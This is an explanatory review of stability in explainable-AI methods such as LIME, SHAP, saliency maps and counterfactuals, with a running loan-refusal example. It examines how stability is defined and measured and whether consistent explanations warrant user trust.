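# Stability as a goal of explainable AI, and whether consistent explanations earn user trust

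## What does it mean to explain an AI decision, and what makes an explanation stable?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of machine-learning research that develops ways of showing people why a model produced a particular output. A model is a program that has learned from past examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an estimated risk of default. A large model may hold millions of learned numbers, and people cannot understand a decision by reading them, so XAI researchers produce explanations meant for people. Many of these researchers also want an explanation to be stable, meaning roughly that it should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and they expect people to trust a system more when its explanations are stable.

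Papers in this field often use a refused loan as an example. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a credit-risk model turns down. Suppose she earns £50,000 and wants to borrow £10,000 over 35 months, figures taken from another fictional application in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024). Suppose also that the model puts her chance of default at 70%.

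*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter that a language model wrote for a refused applicant in a German credit dataset. Alice's lender might send her a similar one. According to the letter, the length of the loan counted most against the applicant, credit history helped, and a loan of about 18 months would have a better chance. The letter is based on a feature attribution, a list that gives each feature of the application (income, loan length, credit history) a number for its contribution to the credit model's output.

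### Four ways to explain the refusal

The methods below all produce post-hoc explanations: a separate procedure computes them after the lender has trained the model.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea is that a model may be very complicated overall and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME makes a large number of altered copies of Alice's application, often several thousand, and runs each through the lender's model to get a predicted risk. It gives each copy a weight, large for copies close to her real application and small for distant ones. It then fits a simple linear formula, limited to a handful of features, to the weighted predictions. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

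$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the lender's model, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to Alice's application $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ under that weighting, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a limit: if the lender's model is strongly non-linear even close to Alice, there may be no linear formula that imitates it well.

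SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, starts from a different question. If the average prediction across applicants is 30% and Alice's is 70%, which features account for the 40 points between them? Suppose only two features matter. Knowing the length of her loan, and nothing else, moves the expected prediction from 30% to 50%. Knowing only her income moves it to 40%. Knowing both gives 70%. If loan length comes first, it gets 20 points and income gets the remaining 20. If income comes first, it gets 10 and loan length gets 30. SHAP averages over the two orders, so loan length receives 25 points and income 15, and the two add up to the 40 that needed explaining. The general formula for feature $i$ is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory,

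$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The sum grows quickly. With 16 features it runs over 32,768 subsets for each one, so general-purpose SHAP software usually works from samples. It must also put something in the place of each "unknown" feature, and it generally takes the values from a sample of other applicants, the background data.

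A gradient saliency map needs no sampling. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman developed it for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where it marks the pixels that need to change least to move the model's score most. For Alice, it would show how steeply her score responds to a slight change in each entry on the form. SHAP measures something different. In a linear model, the gradient for income is the weight $w$ that the model puts on income, while the SHAP value (if the features are independent) is $w$ times the difference between Alice's income and the average. An applicant with an exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large the weight.

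A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome, without describing how the model works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. In Alice's case, which follows Jiang and colleagues, the figure is £55,000. The usual procedure searches for the smallest change to the application that reverses the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that several counterfactuals can hold at once. Either a higher income or a shorter loan might have been enough for Alice.

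### Five changes that an explanation might be expected to survive

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. A complete definition must specify what that something is, and researchers have tested at least five possibilities.

The simplest case is a rerun. Hwang and colleagues computed a SHAP explanation for a refusal like Alice's, and the leading features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. When they ran the same software again on the same model and application, the leading features were savings, checking account status and credit history. The model refused the application with high confidence both times. The explanations differed because each run drew a different random sample of background data. This case shows that two runs can share none of their top three reasons, but Hwang and colleagues chose it as an illustration,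 so it doesn't show that this usually happens.

LIME has the same weakness, although Ribeiro and colleagues described it as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Working with credit-risk data, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) warn in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that repeated runs under identical conditions can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) mentions that a user can prevent this by fixing the random seed. Alice would then get the same draw every time, but another seed would have been just as legitimate. A plain saliency map always passes the rerun test because computing it involves no randomness.

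A more demanding test of stability is to change the input slightly. Suppose Alice corrects her income from £50,000 to £50,100 and the predicted risk hardly changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that the explanation should hardly change either. On a toy dataset with two features, they found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but considerably different ones for some neighbouring points when the classifier was a small neural network.

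A lender can make this kind of change just by recording a fact differently. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict income from US census data, froze it, and then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people examined. But depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of the 120 kept their predicted class while the SHAP value for age shifted by more than nearly all of the shifts that reruns alone produce. The ranking of features barely changed. Whether these explanations count as stable therefore depends on whether one compares the SHAP values or only the ranking.

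Some of these shifts may not be faults in the explanation method. In Patel's experiment, the model did receive a different age. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not. If the lender's model gives erratic results for applications similar to Alice's, an accurate explanation may have to be erratic too. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) add that the problem can start with the user, whose idea of which applications are alike may not match how the model treats them.

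Lenders also retrain their models, on newer data or on a rebalanced version of the old data. Jiang and colleagues describe an applicant in Alice's position who raises her income to £55,000 as advised and applies again, but the updated model rejects her. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) distinguishes minor updates on similar data, which should not invalidate a good counterfactual, from drastic changes after a major shift in the data, when one may want the explanation to change too. Retraining can also leave explanations largely unchanged. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), adding synthetic examples of the rarer class to a credit dataset left the overall SHAP ranking of features almost intact, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But that ranking averages over many applicants, so Alice's own list could change even if the average did not.

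An explanation can also change with the method used to produce it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. If Alice had a bankruptcy on file, her lender could not use those two results to tell her whether it had hurt her application.

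Sometimes the disagreement comes from a setting within one method, such as the choice of comparison group. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The missed payments were the main reason for the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed. Credit use became the main reason when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their credit on average. Both answers are valid, and the official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, describe more than one acceptable comparison group. A lender therefore has to choose a comparison group before it can explain a refusal.

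The last candidate is the wording of the question, which matters when the system is a language model that Alice or a loan officer can ask directly. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model assessed two versions of a request for $73,937 to pay for a holiday. It rejected the casually worded one, calling the holiday a "significant red flag", and approved the formal one, citing very low risk. Since the decision changed along with the reasons, the instability may lie in the model's judgement as much as in its explanation. A cleaner test keeps the case fixed and rewords only the request for an explanation. In such a test, reported in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models predicted whether their answer would change if one of their inputs were missing. The original prompt included a remark that the same answer was to be expected when the missing input added nothing. Without that remark,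 the median rate at which the models predicted a change rose from 10.3% to 32.0% on one dataset.

### One word for several properties

Papers do not agree on these terms. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "robustness" to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Jiang and colleagues use it for four things, including staying valid after a model update and after imprecise execution, as when Alice reaches £55,100 instead of exactly £55,000. In their literature search, they tried "consistent" and "stable" as alternatives to "robust". *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) and *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 sources on evaluating explanations, both define "consistency" as stability across reruns. *Unifying VXAI* reserves "continuity" for stability across similar inputs. Lundberg and Lee instead use "consistency" for the mathematical axiom that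 if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, the feature's attribution must not fall.

From here on, "stability" covers all five changes, with the change named each time. "Consistency" means agreement among the explanations one person sees, or among those that different methods or runs give for one case.

### Stable, faithful, plausible

Stability concerns how explanations compare with one another. It is separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility its standard form.

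An explanation can be stable and plausible but wrong about the model it explains. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a service in which a language model writes short explanations of credit risk. The prompt contains the main features and whether each one raised or lowered the risk, and the service switches off random sampling, so the same prompt should produce the same text on every run. An audit still found explanations that reversed the direction of a feature's effect. For example, a letter might list Alice's existing credit lines as a reason for refusal when they lowered her estimated risk. The letter would be stable under reruns, and plausible because other debts are a sensible reason to turn someone down, but it would be wrong about the credit model, and Alice might close accounts that were helping her.

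She could not have found the error by reading more carefully. The letter in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* looks much the same, but a check found that it matched the underlying SHAP values in size, direction and order. That check compared the letter only with the SHAP values, not with the model, and Hwang and colleagues' rerun showed how much two sets of SHAP values for the same refusal can differ.

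An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation made no sense as a reason, but it was useful because it exposed a model that nobody should have deployed. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

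The judge's mistake is misplaced trust. Trust is a person's attitude of willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. A loan officer may report little trust in a model and still refuse every loan it advises against. Following the model's advice when it is wrong is overreliance. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the officer would trust the model less if it were less trustworthy. Explanations do not automatically produce warranted trust. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that people tend to accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

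## Why do researchers treat stability as a central goal?

Researchers who ask for stable explanations usually share a broader belief that explaining a system makes people trust it. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call this the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system or is affected by its decisions. Kästner and colleagues quote many XAI papers that assert some version of the hypothesis, and fewer in which researchers hope only for "appropriate" trust.

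The evidence does not support the hypothesis in its general form. In the studies that Kästner and colleagues reviewed, explanations sometimes raised trust, sometimes made no difference and sometimes lowered it. They suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system completely. The person may be unable to follow the explanation or use it to judge the system. Or the explanation may expose a fault in the system, in which case lower trust is the right response.

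If providing explanations is not enough to build trust, their quality may make the difference. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that many assumed explainability builds trust but rarely discussed whether the explanations were accurate or reliable. Stability is one quality that might matter. The four main arguments for it do not all call for the same kind of stability.

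### Conflicting reasons for one decision

Suppose that one SHAP run on the model that refused Alice attributes 12 points of her predicted risk to her savings and 8 to the size of the loan, and that a second run on the same model and application gives 8 and 12. Because the model reached its decision in one definite way, the two runs cannot both be right about which feature counted more, and Alice cannot tell which to believe. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly worry that, without stability, an explanation can change when nothing in the model's behaviour accounts for the change.

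But explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Low savings and a large loan can both have counted against Alice, and the runs conflict only because they rank the two differently. Even different rankings can both be correct if they answer different questions, for example by using different comparison groups. The argument is therefore strongest when someone reruns one method with the same settings on the same case. It is weaker when two methods disagree, and it does not apply to retraining, since a retrained model may have reached its decision differently.

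Even for reruns, people tend to conclude too much from this argument. Conflicting reasons show that there is an error, but stable reasons can also be wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues give the extreme example of a method that names the same concept for every decision. The evidential argument therefore supports using stability to check faithfulness, but it gives no reason to want stability for its own sake.

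### Advice that outlasts retraining

A person refused a loan may need months to act on the explanation, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) describe an applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal and works to earn more. An update then makes credit score the main factor, so the higher salary is less likely to secure the loan. Meyer and colleagues conclude that "explanation stability implies actionability", meaning that people can keep acting on the reasons they were given if those reasons stay roughly the same through retraining. This argument applies even if both explanations described the model accurately when they were given.

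The word "implies" is too strong for feature attributions, which rank features without specifying how much of each is enough. Suppose Alice's lender retrains its model, and the income it requires from people like her rises from £55,000 to £60,000. If income remains the main reason for refusals, her explanation would be perfectly stable, but the model would still refuse her at £55,000.

A more basic difficulty is that the applicant's disappointment comes from the change in the model. If credit score has become the main factor, a letter that still gave salary as the reason would be stable but would mislead the next applicant. Alice needs a model that still counts the change she made in her favour, or a lender that honours its earlier advice. Meyer and colleagues in effect accept this, since they try to make explanations more stable by changing how the model is trained rather than changing the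 explanation methods.

A steadier model may make worse decisions, for example if it still depends on salary after salary has stopped predicting repayment. Meyer and colleagues mostly compared models of similar accuracy, and found that training choices with little effect on accuracy can have a large effect on stability, so some of the instability is avoidable. But they simulated new data by adding random noise to the training set or, for one dataset on life expectancy, by adding the records from 2012 onwards. A lender can learn little from these tests about what to do after a sudden change in its market.

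### Predictability as a basis of trust

The psychological argument starts from research on trust between people. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) draws on work about trust between colleagues, which distinguishes a "knowledge-based" trust that forms fairly quickly and depends mainly on how predictable the other party is. The paper infers that an explanation will probably make users more confident that a system is predictable, and so more trusting, even if it does not make the system's workings transparent. By extension, stable explanations should raise trust, because explanations that keep changing make a system look unpredictable.

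The research behind the first premise was about behaviour. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, surveyed established couples and divided trust into predictability, dependability and faith, which they took to develop in that order. A scoring key for their questionnaire from York University defines predictability as the consistency and stability of a partner's specific behaviours, judged by past experience. In the version on PsyToolkit, a website for psychological surveys, respondents say whether their partner "behaves in a very consistent manner" and whether they know how the partner will act from one day to the next.

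One of the questionnaire's dependability items does concern explanations. Respondents say whether they remain confident that their partner is telling the truth even when the partner's excuses sound unlikely. Someone who trusts a partner a great deal will accept a poor explanation. The XAI argument depends on the reverse, that good explanations produce trust.

Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants for firm conclusions. Consistency plays a modest role in the later work Rempel describes. Over two years, changes in couples' trust depended more on the motives partners saw in each other than on how their conflicts turned out. Among people who had tried to rebuild trust after a betrayal, acts that showed commitment predicted success beyond what apologies or extreme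 consistency predicted.

Muir proposed a version of the three-part model for machines in 1994. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested it in two experiments on a simulated process plant and found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Muir and Moray had also predicted that trust would grow from predictability to dependability to faith, but according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later re-examination, their results suggested the opposite order. That order is also uncertain, because FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments, from 2021, as failed on the grounds that the data patterns did not match the originals.

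The most useful source for separating behaviour from explanations is a review of this whole literature. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, sort the information that supports trust into three kinds:

- Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is.
- Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended.

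The reasons for a loan refusal are process information, whereas the predictability of the lender's decisions belongs to performance. Either can be stable when the other is not. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on a refusal like Alice's, the decision stayed the same and only the reasons changed. Conversely, a model might treat nearly identical applicants differently while its lender cites credit history in every refusal. Research on predictable behaviour suggests that people would trust the first model and distrust the second, but a person who judged by the stability of the explanations would wrongly do the opposite.

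Lee and See offer a way to repair the argument. They point out that people use one kind of information to infer another, and that trust is likely to suffer when those inferences do not fit together. A loan officer who sees two different sets of reasons for the same refusal might well conclude that the model has no consistent basis for its decisions. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the studies of couples and plant operators did not test it. Testing it requires experiments in which people see consistent or conflicting explanations.

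Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, which means that it matches what the system can do, so a rise in trust is not always a success. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. If stable explanations raised trust in good and bad models alike, they would make such errors more likely.

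### Reasons that an auditor can reproduce

People other than users also need explanations. Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* that national and international guidelines treat explainability as central to trustworthy AI, and someone has to check whether the explanations are good. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) define accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met specific standards, and reproducibility as systematically obtaining similar results under specific conditions.

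These definitions suggest an argument for stable explanations, though Paterakis and colleagues do not make it. An auditor who suspects that a lender refused Alice on improper grounds has to find out the actual grounds. If the software gives different reasons each time it runs, the auditor can neither confirm nor refute the lender's account. A dishonest lender could also rerun the software until it produced a harmless-looking list.

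Yet a lender can make its explanations reproducible without making them stable, just by storing the model, the random seed and the background data. An auditor who loads these will get exactly the reasons that Alice received, even if the lender tried a hundred seeds and chose the one whose result it liked. To detect this, the auditor would have to try other seeds and see how much the reasons vary. Accountability therefore requires good records first, but stability across reruns also matters because the auditor can use it to judge how far to rely on a single list of reasons.

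An auditor can also do some checks without explanations. To find out whether a model penalises older applicants, for instance, the auditor may only need to change the age on a set of applications and compare the decisions.

Paterakis and colleagues describe trustworthiness as the primary objective of explainability and divide it into four dimensions: stability, explainability, responsibility and human-centred design. They define stability as the ability of an AI system to be robust and reproducible, so they are again asking for steady behaviour from the system, not for stable explanations. They place accountability under responsibility and do not link it directly to stability.

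### Where stability ranks among the goals

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues compare the criteria that earlier frameworks used and propose seven of their own, which allows a more direct test of how central stability is. They suggest a rough order of importance but warn that it depends on the application.

| Criterion | What it requires | Suggested priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, correctly and completely | The foundation |
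| Consistency | Repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation | Important, but less crucial than fidelity |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations, even when someone tries to manipulate them | Important, but less crucial than fidelity |
| Parsimony | The explanation is brief | After the criteria above |
| Plausibility | The explanation fits what people expect | After the criteria above |
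| Coverage | Every case gets an explanation | A bonus |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and works with many models | A bonus |

Dembinsky and colleagues list stability twice in the table, as consistency and as continuity, and rank both below fidelity, their word for faithfulness. They argue that an explanation that need not be correct can be completely arbitrary, which would defeat the purpose of XAI. Researchers have also put more effort into measuring fidelity. Of the 41 groups of metrics in the review, 18 measure it directly and only two measure consistency. But these counts are weak evidence about importance, since Dembinsky and colleagues think consistency has few metrics because it is easy to quantify.

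Dembinsky and colleagues also reject the expectation, found in several earlier frameworks, that different models trained on the same data should yield similar explanations, because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. This possibility is known as the Rashomon effect. If one lender's model refuses Alice because of her income and another's because of the length of the loan, faithful explanations ought to differ.

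Understanding is a separate goal from both faithfulness and stability. Kästner and colleagues want engineers to aim first for trustworthiness and only then for trust. They call a system trustworthy to a person if it works properly and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer-detection system might be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to his oncologist friend, who has no insight into it. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist a justification if she can follow it, but an incomprehensible list of numbers could not, even if it were the same on every run.

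In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, which focuses on medical AI, Ferrario and Loi (2022) also connect explanations with the justification for regarding a system as trustworthy, and they relate that justification to the need to monitor the system during use. If this is right, an explanation is valuable when it gives a doctor good grounds for monitoring the system less closely, and stability alone is not enough to make it valuable.

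Other researchers care most about the decisions people make with a system's help. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) argues that the real aim behind talk of appropriate trust is appropriate reliance, meaning that people should follow a system's advice when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. More trust does not guarantee this. Paterakis and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, including incorrect ones.

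Visser and colleagues add that an explanation can help by showing that a prediction deserves acceptance or by exposing one that does not, and that XAI researchers tend to neglect the second use. Unstable explanations can be informative in this second way. If two similar applicants receive very different reasons, a loan officer may take this as a sign that the model is erratic in such cases and review both applications again. A method that smoothed out the difference would remove that warning without making the model any less erratic.

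## How is stability measured, and how stable are explanations in practice?

Whether an explanation counts as stable depends partly on how researchers measure changes in it. They have proposed many measures, and the same pair of explanations can be similar by one reasonable measure and different by another. A claim that explanations are stable or unstable therefore means little unless readers know which measure the researchers used and what they changed.

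### Small changes to an image

Much of this research follows an experiment that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou reported in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They took 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice and the classifier kept the same label. They then used saliency maps and two related methods to identify the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change. Even when they raised or lowered each pixel at random, the two sets overlapped by less than 30% on average. Alterations designed to disturb the explanation had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a truck, they moved the important region from the truck to a cloud above it.

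The 30% figure probably overstates the harm from random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. If a pixel drops out of the top 1,000 and its neighbour replaces it, a person looking at the map would see much the same region. The designed alterations are better evidence that an explanation can change in a way people would notice, but they show what an attacker could do rather than what usually happens.

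Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the model. A saliency map shows the gradient of the model's score $S$, and when the input $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient itself changes. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the saliency map stays the same whatever the input. A deep network curves in many directions, and an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore do not blame the saliency method. It correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both points, and the network's sensitivity really does differ between them.

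A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a way to express this kind of instability as a single number. Their local Lipschitz estimate for an input $x$ is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for $x$, and $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it. The fraction divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. If two applications are 0.1 apart and their explanations are 0.3 apart, the ratio is 3. The estimate is the largest such ratio near $x$, so it describes the worst case, and lower is more stable. Where tiny changes make no sense, as with a yes-or-no feature, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare $x$ only with real cases in the dataset that lie close to it.

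Finding the largest ratio takes a search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 40 tries for LIME and SHAP, which are slow, and 200 for gradient-based methods. LIME and SHAP were still generally less stable, even though a shorter search tends to miss the worst cases and make a method look more stable than it is. The gradient-based methods were sometimes unstable too. One classifier gave a photograph of a dog a 0.7308 probability of being a bull mastiff and an altered copy 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps looked very different.

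Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of their estimate is ideal for every purpose, and they use the estimate only to compare explanation methods. A lender could use it to choose between two methods, but could not conclude from a value of 3 that Alice's explanation was unstable.

### Disagreement between methods

A distance between two lists of numbers is little use when the lists come from different methods. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear formula and SHAP reports shares of a prediction. They looked at the leading features instead. In the interviews, 84% had often met disagreement between methods, and the same share, though not necessarily the same people, said that the set of top features was the most important information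 they used. Krishna and colleagues turned this into a measure called feature agreement:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k},$$

where $\text{top}_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest attributions in explanation $E$, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. If two explanations share two of their top three features, the score is 2/3. Because 72% of the interviewees also cared about order, Krishna and colleagues added a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Another version counts it only if both explanations give it the same direction, which would catch the conflict over bankruptcy that one interviewee recalled.

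They then compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed on more than 95% of the top regions, but two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is practically no relationship. This contrast may be partly because there are far fewer ways to rank a few dozen regions than many thousands of pixels.

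The number of features also affects the score. For one dataset on criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five from seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6 even if the methods had nothing in common. Random choice would give about 0.71 on average, so a score of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A data scientist can use the measures to detect that LIME and SHAP disagree about Alice, but not to determine which is right.

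### One change, several verdicts

A more recent measure is meant for business use. The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), which Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning no change at all. The calculation makes $K$ slightly altered copies of a case, $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$, known as neighbours, and explains each of them:

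$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j} w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_{j} w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{1/r_j}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $r_j$ is its rank in the original explanation. The numerator is the average change in the attributions, and the denominator is the size of the original attributions. The weights $w_j$ make a change in the leading feature count twice as much as the same change in the second feature and three times as much as in the third. Văduva and colleagues chose these weights because managers look mainly at the top few reasons.

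Suppose an explanation gives loan length 0.30, savings 0.20 and income 0.10. The applicant corrects her income by £100, and the new explanation gives loan length 0.20, savings 0.30 and income 0.10. The same two features rank highest in both explanations, so top-2 feature agreement is a perfect 1.0.

For CIES, the weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The weighted change is $\frac{6}{11}\times 0.10 + \frac{3}{11}\times 0.10 \approx 0.082$, and the weighted size of the original explanation is $\frac{6}{11}\times 0.30 + \frac{3}{11}\times 0.20 + \frac{2}{11}\times 0.10 \approx 0.236$. With this single neighbour, CIES is $1 - 0.082/0.236 \approx 0.65$. Văduva and colleagues mark scores above 0.8 as highly credible in one of their charts, so this explanation would fall well short. The results vary even more when other common measures are included.

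| Measure | What it compares | Result for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 feature agreement | Which two features lead | 1.0 |
| Cosine similarity | The overall pattern of the attributions, ignoring their scale | 0.93 |
| CIES, one neighbour | The size of each change, weighted by rank | 0.65 |
| Correlation | Whether the same features are above or below average | 0.50 |
| Top-2 rank agreement | Which feature holds each of the first two places | 0 |
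| Local Lipschitz ratio | The distance between the explanations, relative to the change in the input | 0.14 divided by the size of the input change |

All of these results are valid. If the lender's letter lists two reasons in no particular order, the applicant would receive the same letter both times, and the perfect score would be fair. If the letter gives only the main reason, that reason would change from loan length to savings, and she might act differently. A measure suits a purpose if it captures changes in the part of the explanation that people will see and use.

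By this standard, CIES has a weakness, because it weights changes by rank but measures only changes in the size of the attributions. Suppose the original attributions are 0.21, 0.20 and 0.10, and the first two swap values. The main reason changes, which is what Văduva and colleagues most want to penalise, but CIES is still about 0.96 because the values have hardly changed. If attributions of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 all grow by half, to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, their ranking and proportions stay the same, but CIES falls to 0.50.

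### How stable are explanations of business models?

Văduva and colleagues tested CIES on 7,043 telecoms customers, some of whom had cancelled, 1,000 German loan applicants, and 1,470 employees, some of whom had resigned. For each dataset they trained four models, each built from many decision trees. A random forest averages trees built independently, while XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They trained every model twice, once on the original data and once after applying SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer outcome. They then took 100 test cases per model, made 20 copies of each with 3% random noise in the numerical features, and computed exact SHAP values. Exact SHAP uses no random sampling, so the scores reflect the change in the input and not variation between runs.

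Most scores were high. Of the 24 combinations of dataset, model and training data, 18 scored above 0.85, and the random forest and CatBoost averaged 0.927 and 0.924. The largest fall came from LightGBM on the employee data. Without SMOTE its CIES was 0.936, and with SMOTE it was 0.700. Meanwhile its F1 score rose from 0.375 to 0.448. F1 combines the share of leavers that the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct, so the model became better at its task while its explanations became more sensitive to noise. (The paper's running text gives slightly different CIES values from its main table, but the fall is about as large.)

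Stability also varied between employees. With SMOTE, individual scores for LightGBM averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0 to 0.89. A manager who knew only the average could not tell whether a small correction to a particular employee's record would change the explanation.

SMOTE lowered CIES in nine of the 12 comparisons and raised it slightly in the other three. All four models lost stability on the employee data, where only 16.1% of people had resigned and SMOTE added the most synthetic examples relative to real ones. The rarity of resignations may have caused this loss, but the employee data also had the most features, and one dataset is not enough to separate the two effects.

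The high scores should also be read with some caution. The noise changed only numerical features. In the German credit data, 13 of the 20 features are categorical, such as the purpose of the loan, so most of each application stayed the same. This may help explain why all eight scores on that dataset were above 0.89. The procedure also rescales the features before adding the noise, so "3%" does not necessarily mean 3% of someone's salary.

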